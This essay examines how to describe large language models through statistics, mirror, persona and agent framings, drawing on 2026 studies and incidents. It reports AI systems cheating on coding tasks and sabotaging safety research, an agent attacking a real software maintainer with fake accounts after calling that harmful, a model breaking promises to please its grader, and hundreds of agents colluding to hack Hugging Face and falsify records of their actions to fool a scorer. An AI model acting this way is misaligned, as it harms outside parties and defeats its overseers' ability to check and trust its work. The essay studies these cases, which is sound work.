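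A model trained on data can do more than rearrange what people already know, as an example in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) shows. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. OpenAI also published a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The word "statistics" is still accurate, because a mathematical model trained on data produced the proof. The proof doesn't show that the model understands anything the way Moshkovitz does, but that is a separate question from what it can do.

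LLMs do have limits, but showing that a limit exists requires an argument about the particular mechanism. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal on transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve strictly more kinds of problem than one that has to answer in a single step. Both are equally "statistics", so we can't tell from that word which problems a model can't solve. Kempt and Lavie also discuss a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that recreating human cognition by computation is intractable. Even if no machine could match the human mind in every respect, machines could still surpass it at particular tasks.

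Calling a system "just statistics" can also discourage people from asking why it fails. Farrell and colleagues attribute hallucinations to models having no conception of truth and simply sampling text. Anthropic found a more specific explanation in Claude. A mechanism inside the model makes it decline to answer by default, and recognizing a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, switches the mechanism off. The mechanism may also switch off when Claude recognizes a name but knows little else about the person, and Claude then makes something up. When the researchers switched it off deliberately, Claude claimed that an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays chess. If other models work similarly, people should be especially careful with half-familiar names, but they wouldn't know that from the description "just statistics".

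### What a mirror reflects, and what it can't do

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes the best-known case for the mirror framing in *The AI Mirror* (2024). A reflection looks like a person without being a second person, and Vallor argues that an LLM's output resembles human thought in the same way. The reflection also shows the past, because models reproduce the patterns that dominated the records they learned from. A society that lets models guide its decisions therefore risks repeating those patterns.

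The mirror metaphor works best for bias, provided the listener understands that people chose what text the AI learned from. Bender and colleagues note that OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The builders of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex. This filtered out pornography and some hate speech, but probably also many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. A listener who hears only that "AI reflects society" may not realize that people made these choices.

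The mirror comparison also explains some of the ways chatbots echo users. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard math problem with a wrong hint, it sometimes worked backward from the hint and invented steps that led to it, so the user got her own mistake back with a justification. The comparison fits flattery less well, because an ordinary mirror doesn't flatter. Bergstrom and West pointed out that chatbots flatter largely because developers train them on people's ratings. Someone who blames human writing in general will overlook the obvious remedy, which is to change the training.

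The same researchers found a case that the mirror framing only partly describes. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which reflects how people explain addition. But it had calculated the answer differently, with one path through the model estimating the rough total while another worked out the last digit.

Harper used the mirror metaphor to argue that LLMs "do not think and feel but instead mimic and mirror". This treats thinking and feeling alike, but imitation may be enough for thinking and not for feeling. A good enough imitation of adding 36 and 59 gives 95, while a good imitation of a feeling may not produce the feeling. Kempt and Lavie similarly argue that simulated reasoning is a kind of reasoning, though a brittle one because it lacks common sense and grounding in experience. The metaphor is therefore a better argument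 against believing what a chatbot says about its feelings than against believing that it can reason, and even for feelings it shows only that the chatbot's statements are weak evidence.

The most serious omission in these descriptions is that AI can act. While writing her essay for The Argument, Piper told Claude Code that a video game it was modifying had crashed and that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. It found the screenshot, read the message and changed the code, and the game worked. A mirror can't do any of that, so someone who thinks of AI as a mirror may worry about what she shows it but has little reason to ask what it has permission to change on her computer.

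### Print, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell and colleagues keep the accurate part of the mirror description but account for more of the people involved. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies as ways to use what other people know. A market price compresses countless facts about production into one number that buyers can act on, though it leaves most of those facts out. A large model does something comparable with text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

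This comparison raises questions that the mirror framing doesn't, such as who profits when a company distributes what others wrote, and whether everyone's writing will become more alike. It also doesn't make AI sound unimportant, as "just" does. Farrell and colleagues insist that comparing AI to print and bureaucracy makes its potential effects look larger, because both changed whole societies.

Farrell and colleagues' denial that large models are intelligent agents is harder to defend. By agents they mean beings that perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and come up with new goals. They allow that future systems might do these things, but coding agents already act, observe the result and change course, although they usually start from a goal that a person has given them. Comparing large models to social technologies doesn't require the denial either, since a tax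 office is a social technology by their own definition and still acts, for example by sending out bills.

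## Are "persona" and "agent" accurate descriptions?

"Persona" is a good account of where a chatbot's manner comes from, but a poor guide to whether the chatbot will do what it says. "Agent" is accurate when the speaker names a goal that predicts what the system does in new situations. Researchers have identified such goals in a few systems, so far only in narrow settings.

### How one character comes out of many

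The fullest version of the persona framing is the persona selection model, a theory that three Anthropic researchers set out in two steps (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*).

Models are first trained to predict text, which teaches them to simulate many characters. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story well, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. The same is true for speeches by real politicians, arguments on web forums and stories about robots.

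In the second step, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Later training changes the Assistant, for instance by making it more knowledgeable or less willing to help with harmful requests. On this theory, the Assistant remains a character built from the ones the model had already learned to simulate.

The theory therefore separates the model from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues freely attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for the public, compares describing the Assistant this way to discussing Hamlet's psychology even though Hamlet isn't real. It also calls the model after the first step of training a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. This is compatible with the persona framing, because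 autocomplete describes how the text gets written, while the persona is who seems to be speaking.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. They list its forerunners, including a 2023 paper by Shanahan and colleagues that described chatbots as playing roles.

### What a model learns from cheating

The best evidence for the theory comes from training that had odd side effects. Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks and found that the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, neither of which the coding tasks taught. According to the theory, Claude learned to act like the sort of character who would cheat, and such a character is more likely than others to be malicious in general.

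The reasoning resembles updating a probability on evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out giving a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious character cheats unasked on half of its tasks and a decent one on 1%. After one example of cheating, the chance that the Assistant is malicious becomes

(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

Now suppose the user asks for the cheating, and that both kinds of character would go along with it 90% of the time. Then the example says nothing about which kind the Assistant is, and the chance stays at 1%. That matches what Anthropic found next. When the researchers explicitly asked Claude to cheat during training, the talk of world domination disappeared. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. (Marks and colleagues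 think it somewhat too strong to say that training literally works like this calculation.)

Marks and colleagues cite supporting evidence from inside a model, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues of versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. One pattern of internal activity controlled the bad behavior more than any other, and the same pattern was active when the model processed quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. So the training seems to have steered the model toward a type of character it could already represent.

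Other evidence is more anecdotal. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that training gave Claude that goal. A journalist who reports such a confession as a discovery about the system's real aims is probably treating a cliché from fiction as evidence.

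### How much the character leaves out

Awkward evidence for the theory is easy to explain away. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it did, answered that it didn't, and then corrected itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if human-like behavior supports the theory and strange behavior counts as a failed portrayal, few conversations could count against it. The training results are better evidence because they could more easily have contradicted the theory.

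Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the character explains. They describe a range of possibilities, from the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask, to the model as an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism that picks whichever character has done best in training.

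The router matters most for what users should expect. Suppose a model can play two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would be lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked about them, but the user would still be misled.

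The evidence does not settle which picture is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that always has its own agenda. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a *user's* message about a coin flip. Heads meant that the Assistant would get a probability puzzle, and tails meant a request to help with mass poisoning. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its later training, the same model was typically about even between the two outcomes in such tests. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced what the model wrote even in the user's turn.

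Longer training on tasks could also change the answer, because it might give LLMs goals that don't come from a human character. Networks that learn chess or Go without human games to copy become very good at winning, and they have no human character to draw on. Marks and colleagues noticed no weakening of their theory in 2025, when training on tasks grew substantially, but this is an impression, and they work at a company that puts a lot of effort into giving Claude a character.

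### Asking a character what it would do

A user who thinks of a chatbot as one character will expect its actions to match its words. For example, she will expect it not to do something it says would be wrong. A test in July 2026 produced a counterexample.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, with some safety filters off, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press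 the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the situation.

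The extra information changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed. It mostly stopped only after they also added a section with instructions not to attack, but it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that suspected this was correct, even though the information it had suggested otherwise. The experiment also covered only cybersecurity challenges, which may bring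 out behavior that other work doesn't.

Still, the experiment undermines a natural use of the persona framing, asking the character what it would do and believing the answer. Steven Schwartz made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. Defenders of the framing can reply, correctly, that people also fail to live up to their principles, especially when absorbed in a hard task. But then the framing fits both a model that does what it says it would do and one that doesn't, and a user can't tell from it which one she has. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, that training in good conduct carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm it.

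So the persona framing does fairly well on literal truth if the speaker presents it as a theory. For it to pass the other two parts of the honesty test, the speaker also needs to say that a character's opinions are weak evidence of what the system will do once it has tools.

### When has a goal earned its place?

Almost any behavior fits some goal if the observer picks the goal afterward. Describing a system as having a goal is justified when that description predicts its behavior in new situations better than one without the goal.

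In a well-known case, a program learned to play a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. It ran to the right through each level and got the coin. "It wants the coin" and "it has learned to run right" predict the same behavior as long as the coin is at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved, the program still ran right, so the second description was the accurate one.

Much early research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want) did not separate the rival explanations this cleanly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and observers took this for a new compound word. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee,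 Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at AISI, see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test for bots. People less often mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

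They also object that many studies didn't control for the simplest explanation, that the model was following instructions. Some experiments instructed a model to reach its goal at all costs, then told it to shut down, and reported that it sometimes resisted. Summerfield and colleagues propose testing the same conflict with a harmless story. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see whether it wavers just as much. If it does, the wavering shows how models handle conflicting instructions and is little evidence of a wish to survive.

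The last objection from Summerfield and colleagues is close to the persona framing. An actor who convincingly plays a gangster has not shown that he would hurt anyone offstage, and a model's conduct in an invented drama likewise may not reveal its goals. This objection works well against staged scenarios but less well for the July incident, in which the maintainer was a real person and nobody had scripted the attack. The researchers do not deny that AI could scheme, and say they want better methods because the danger should be taken seriously.

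### Pleasing the grader

A July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, comes much closer to meeting these demands. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. This is hard to tell from the model's behavior, because a model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

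The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of the model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never showed an AI acting on either preference, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

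Giving the grader and the leadership opposite wishes was essential. In early trials with a single authority's preference, models inferred that the other authorities probably shared it, so a model that went along with the grader might have been trying to serve its developers.

Next, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. The measure is the difference

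gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards finishing) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty)

Competing explanations predict different gaps. If a model has a habit of breaking promises, the gap should be near zero. If it follows its developers' wishes, the gap should be negative, because the leadership wants honesty exactly when the grader doesn't. If it aims to please the grader, the gap should be large and positive. The table shows the results for two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

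| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The 87% alone would be weak evidence, because the late version broke its promise about as often before it was given any documents. A fixed habit can't explain the fall to 9%. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

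Højmark and colleagues also tested the model on choices of pure style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents set the grader against users, leadership or the law, the model sided with the grader more and more over the training run. Its choices changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the late version had not just become better at absorbing documents.

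This is about as strong a case as anyone has made for describing an LLM as having goals, but it is narrow. It rests on one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and on versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. Training a model on invented documents might also change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the kind of task, so the description may not fit even the late version in ordinary conversation.

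An explanation that names a specific goal also gives people something to check. A system that aims at good grades will produce work that looks right to whatever is checking it, so its errors should be concentrated where checking is weak. People can't predict where errors will be if they are told only that "AI has its own goals."

### Two models that never delivered an attack

The same test can help readers interpret a score of zero. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to find the main reason each gave for not trying.

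| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

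Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver an attack, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested one, which Opus 5.5 never did. Their reasoning also suggests that if an attack became easier, GPT-5.5 might attempt it and Opus 5.5 might not. This is limited evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior. The newer Claude models also suspected that their conduct was being tested in many more cases than Mythos 5 did, so their low rates could come from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret too.

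Järviniemi and colleagues use Mythos 5's excuses as evidence of its goal. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they recorded favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Random sloppiness should have produced some errors in the other direction. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is finishing the assigned task, though they concede this is hard to establish. Anthropic reached a similar view of separate incidents with its models, finding biased reasoning and "recklessness".

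Mythos 5 might be better described as pushing to finish the task by any route that nobody had clearly ruled out. The simpler description, "it aims to finish the task", fits the way it carried on through 16 warnings, but fits less well with the fact that an explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The fuller description is also more useful than "rogue AI" to someone writing the model's instructions.

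### Goals, feelings and responsibility

Good evidence that a system has a goal does not show that it feels anything or that it should be held responsible for what it does, but listeners may well confuse these ideas. The people in Chen and colleagues' experiment rated intentions and free will much as they rated emotions, which suggests that people associate them. Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing that an AI has goals makes people think it has feelings.

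The evidence for goals is different from the evidence for feelings. Højmark and colleagues showed that a model had a goal by changing one of its beliefs and observing that its behavior changed accordingly, a procedure that would work equally well on a system with no inner life. The obvious evidence for feelings is what a chatbot says, but the persona framing, like the mirror framing, gives a reason to discount it. If a model is writing lines for a human-like character, it will express joy and distress because a person in that position would.

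An emotional tone in an AI's writing can be a useful warning about its performance, whether or not there is any feeling behind it. Marks and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if in a panic while playing Pokémon, and that its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. They consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences. They also recommend generally treating the Assistant *as if* it had moral status, partly because a model might otherwise portray the Assistant as resenting its treatment. A reader could easily mistake that advice for a finding that Claude suffers.

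Mythos 5 was responsible for the attack in the sense that it chose the method and nobody told it to. Responsibility can also mean being answerable, but a model can't compensate a maintainer or redesign a test. UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and it now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. If a system pursues its task past the limits that people assumed, those who give it access have more to guard against. Anthropic reports that UK AISI's cyber tests no longer include internet access by default.

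## How should the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents be described?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let researchers from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior on its premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they cooperated on ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked, and in their written reasoning they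 recognized that the attack was outside their task.

The investigators had six days and a huge amount of material, so they left much of the reading to AI systems that often made mistakes. OpenAI also limited the investigation to what the agents did and why, excluding how well its own safeguards had worked. A journalist who relies on this investigation will have far more material about the agents than about the people running the test, whatever words she chooses.

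### One break-in, five framings

The table gives a fair version of each framing and a guess at what a listener would take from it.

| Framing | Description of the break-in | What to expect next | Who seems answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Models kept adding likely next steps to records of hacking attempts, and other software carried them out. | More hacking when the text so far is about hacking, but no particular reason to expect teamwork | OpenAI, which connected the models to tools |
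| Statistics | Training had strengthened whatever raised test scores, and cheating came with it. | Similar behavior wherever conditions resemble training | OpenAI, which chose what to train on and measure |
| Mirror | The agents reproduced what people have written about hackers and loyal teams. | Whatever hackers do in such writing | Nobody in particular |
| Persona | Models played determined hackers who were loyal to their team. | The same character in other tasks, unless something brings out a different one | OpenAI, which shaped the character |
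| Agent | The agents were trying to get passing scores and attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. | Attempts on anything that might reveal or change a score | The agents, then OpenAI |

The agent description leads to the most specific expectation because it names a goal. It fits OpenAI's disclosure that agents got into more of its own systems after July 13, although Wijk and colleagues didn't examine that period and can't confirm the motive. The statistics description leads to a similar expectation, but only because this version includes what training rewarded, which "it's just statistics" would leave out.

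### The dispute over "civilizations"

On August 29, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in what he called plain English. He described three secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell over three months, and agents that became "giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" things and died.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, replied the next day that the account was "dangerously misleading". He argued that such language distracts from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, misleads people about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. In his view, the agents follow their code as water finds its way down a slope. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of Seth's post.

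Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, objected to similar language a day before Patel's essay came out. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had described "self-sacrificing altruistic behavior" by the agents, and Kasirzadeh called on safety researchers to drop loaded words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". But Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned on September 1 of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of these systems only as tools will assume they are more passive and less intelligent than they are.

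*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), a survey for Nosian Magazine, collects these posts and others. Hurley found three objections to human terms: they overstate the evidence, they shift responsibility away from companies, and they prepare the public to grant AI a moral standing it hasn't earned. Defenders consider human terms the most accurate available and think that avoiding them makes it harder to see what is coming. Hurley rejects a theory that people's views follow their employer's culture. Within OpenAI, for instance, chief executive Sam Altman insists that AI is a tool, while a researcher known online as roon favors human terms. Her survey describes the arguments but can't show how common each view is, because it relies on a handful of prominent posts.

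Others described the agents in similar terms to Patel. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a "new boss" and agents that "sacrificed their own". Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called the agents' "selflessness" scary in *Import AI 471*. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), who analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, report that researchers increasingly write this way too.

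### Do human terms overstate the evidence?

Some do, but the disputed words make very different claims.

| Word | What it claims | Evidence from the investigation | Closer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wanted" a passing score | A goal | Good: days of varied effort, mostly toward the same end | "Were trying to get" |
| "Assumed" | A belief, possibly false | Good: they tried to get around a check that didn't exist | "Assumed" |
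| "Giddy with excitement" | A feeling | Only wording, such as "OH MY GOD!" in one agent's reasoning | "Wrote in an excited tone" |
| "Sacrificed" | Giving up something valuable for others | Mixed: some risked failing, but often had little to lose | "Risked failing their own task" |
| "Died" | The end of a life | None | "Stopped running" |
| "Civilization" | A whole society | Weak: they had roles and shared rules, but mostly worked on cheating a test | "Group" |

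Seth objects to "assumed" as firmly as to "died", but it is hard to explain the attack without "assumed" or a synonym. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face to get around that check. OpenAI had never set it up, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

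Water responds to the slope that exists, but to predict what these agents would do, an observer needed to know that they had wrongly inferred from a research paper about the test that there was a check. Seth could correctly reply that the paper was just another input to a program. But "the agents assumed there was a check" is the shortest way to say which input mattered, and it doesn't imply that they were conscious.

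Seth's wording can also mislead. The agents' behavior came from training, and nobody wrote instructions for the attack. But someone who hears that agents do "what their code tells them to do" may conclude that a programmer at OpenAI wrote such instructions, or that reading the code would have revealed the attack.

Kasirzadeh's objection to "self-sacrificing" is stronger. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others with little computing budget left and pressing them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' chances. One recruiter argued that its target was already disqualified and so had no score to lose. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments", which describes the behavior without presenting it as heroic. They still write that agents "believed" or were "motivated". Researchers can therefore drop the loaded words and keep ordinary ones for goals and beliefs.

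de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, makes a more general objection. He built a small neural network inside that video game to show that, in principle, a system made of game pieces or LEGO could display the same apparently human attributes as an LLM. He doesn't conclude that LLMs lack them, only that researchers need to state in advance what they would measure. Goals can meet that demand, as the experiments that changed a model's beliefs about its grader showed. The evidence from the break-in is weaker, because nobody changed the agents' beliefs about the scorer to see whether they would stop.

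### Do human terms excuse OpenAI?

The economist Christian Catalini argued that describing AI in human terms points people toward "the wrong problem and the wrong solution". He blamed a race between AI companies in which security slows everyone down, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. OpenAI's own conduct warranted scrutiny. The company acknowledged in its technical report that its safeguards had failed, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that it had been unaware of the attack. Yet in July, OpenAI had said that two of its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), an Associated Press story.

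*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, by Goedecke, compares the agents to overenthusiastic interns. If OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without denying that interns have minds. The logic is sound, but listeners may still shift some of the blame away from OpenAI, as people did with the user in Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories. It is unclear how far that finding applies to OpenAI, which both built the agents and set their task.

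Plainer wording alone barely changed blame in Hou and colleagues' experiment, so the subject of a sentence may matter more than its verb. For example, "The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had failed to contain" attributes a goal to the agents and still names the company.

### Do they invite unearned moral standing?

At least one reader praised an agent's conduct as if it were a person's. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". The commenter was responding to the investigators' fairly restrained prose, so removing Patel's flourishes would not have prevented the comment. The commenter may have wanted to set an example for future models rather than to claim that this one could suffer.

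Calling the standing "unearned" assumes an answer to the open question of whether AI can be conscious. Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, while Goedecke replies that nobody knows whether conscious artificial minds are possible. If the question is open, the claim that "they do not experience anything" goes beyond the evidence, and so does the word "giddy". It is safer to say that the break-in provides no good evidence of feelings.

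In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2026) calls AIs "sequence completion engines" without underlying motivations. Yet he also warns that people may be unable to control a system that "believes it may be conscious". He denies that AI has moral standing on the grounds that it only completes sequences, but he has to attribute beliefs to it to explain the danger he fears.

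### Does avoiding them hide useful patterns?

Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor, mocked the word "civilizations" by pointing out that the agents "just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive". His description is accurate and useful to whoever sets the permissions on the drive, but it leaves out what the agents were writing about. An investigator would want to know that, just as a detective would want to know what bank robbers said in the text messages they used to plan a robbery.

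Goedecke thinks human terms predict such behavior better. Someone who expects agents to be broadly human-like needs no special theory to explain why they divided up work, helped each other and sometimes argued, but someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each behavior. Patel defended human terms similarly in an addendum, saying the behavior is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

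Both were writing after the event, when it is easy to find a description that fits. Predicting the behavior beforehand is harder, and experts did not do it well. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator recalls hearing that agents had left notes for each other and assuming this meant something milder, such as agents occasionally coming across each other's files. Even someone used to thinking of AI as agents did not expect 1,200 of them to form teams.

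Human terms can also lead to false predictions. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung distinguishes between comparing AI to people to predict what it does and treating it as human in every respect. Someone who took the comparison too far would have ruled out the attack, because a person wouldn't go to such lengths for a stupid test.

The agents also showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, although they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions and a scorer with full access could have read the reasoning. Human conspirators would probably have hidden it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that these models may never have learned to guard their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. In the cases the investigators saw, agents who discussed falsifying records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, whereas "secret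 civilization" suggests a plot against humans.

So an observer needs to know what the agents were trying to do, what they took to be true, and what their training had rewarded. Catalini offered their training as an alternative to explaining their behavior in human terms. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), he wrote that there was no evil intent and that the agents were "solving the problem" that developers had repeatedly trained them on. But something that is solving a problem has a goal, so his explanation rules out malice but is still compatible with describing the systems as agents.

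### What newsrooms now advise

In September 2026, the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. That advice is useful under any framing, and two of its four points direct attention to people. Avoiding "want" is less helpful than avoiding "feel", because a reporter covering the break-in has to say what the agents were trying to achieve.

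*AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli's column in Columbia Journalism Review, quotes this guidance and supports it. Navaroli describes a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier trip that the password was a last name and room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment or reached superintelligence. The comparison makes the break-in seem less mysterious, but it does so by likening an AI to a person. Navaroli even attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", which is close to the agent framing.

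In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, Weatherby (2026) grants that some human terms are harmless, such as calling a chatbot "you". He objects to those that he thinks have produced panic about out-of-control AI and are now spreading to headlines and policy. His example is Anthropic's comparison between Edmund in *King Lear*, who decides to become as wicked as people think he is, and models that learn to cheat. Anthropic's experiments with cheating give the comparison some support, but newspaper readers are more likely to remember the villain than the experiments.

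### Rewriting a sentence about the break-in

The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that describing AI systems in human terms can hide important limits of these systems. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) sets out their method for removing such terms. Writers notice the human terms, find alternatives and make a habit of using them. The alternatives describe what people build or use a system for, and make people the ones who act. For example, "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". "Goal" becomes "success condition", and "AI agent" becomes "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", although Bender and Inie are open to better suggestions for that one.

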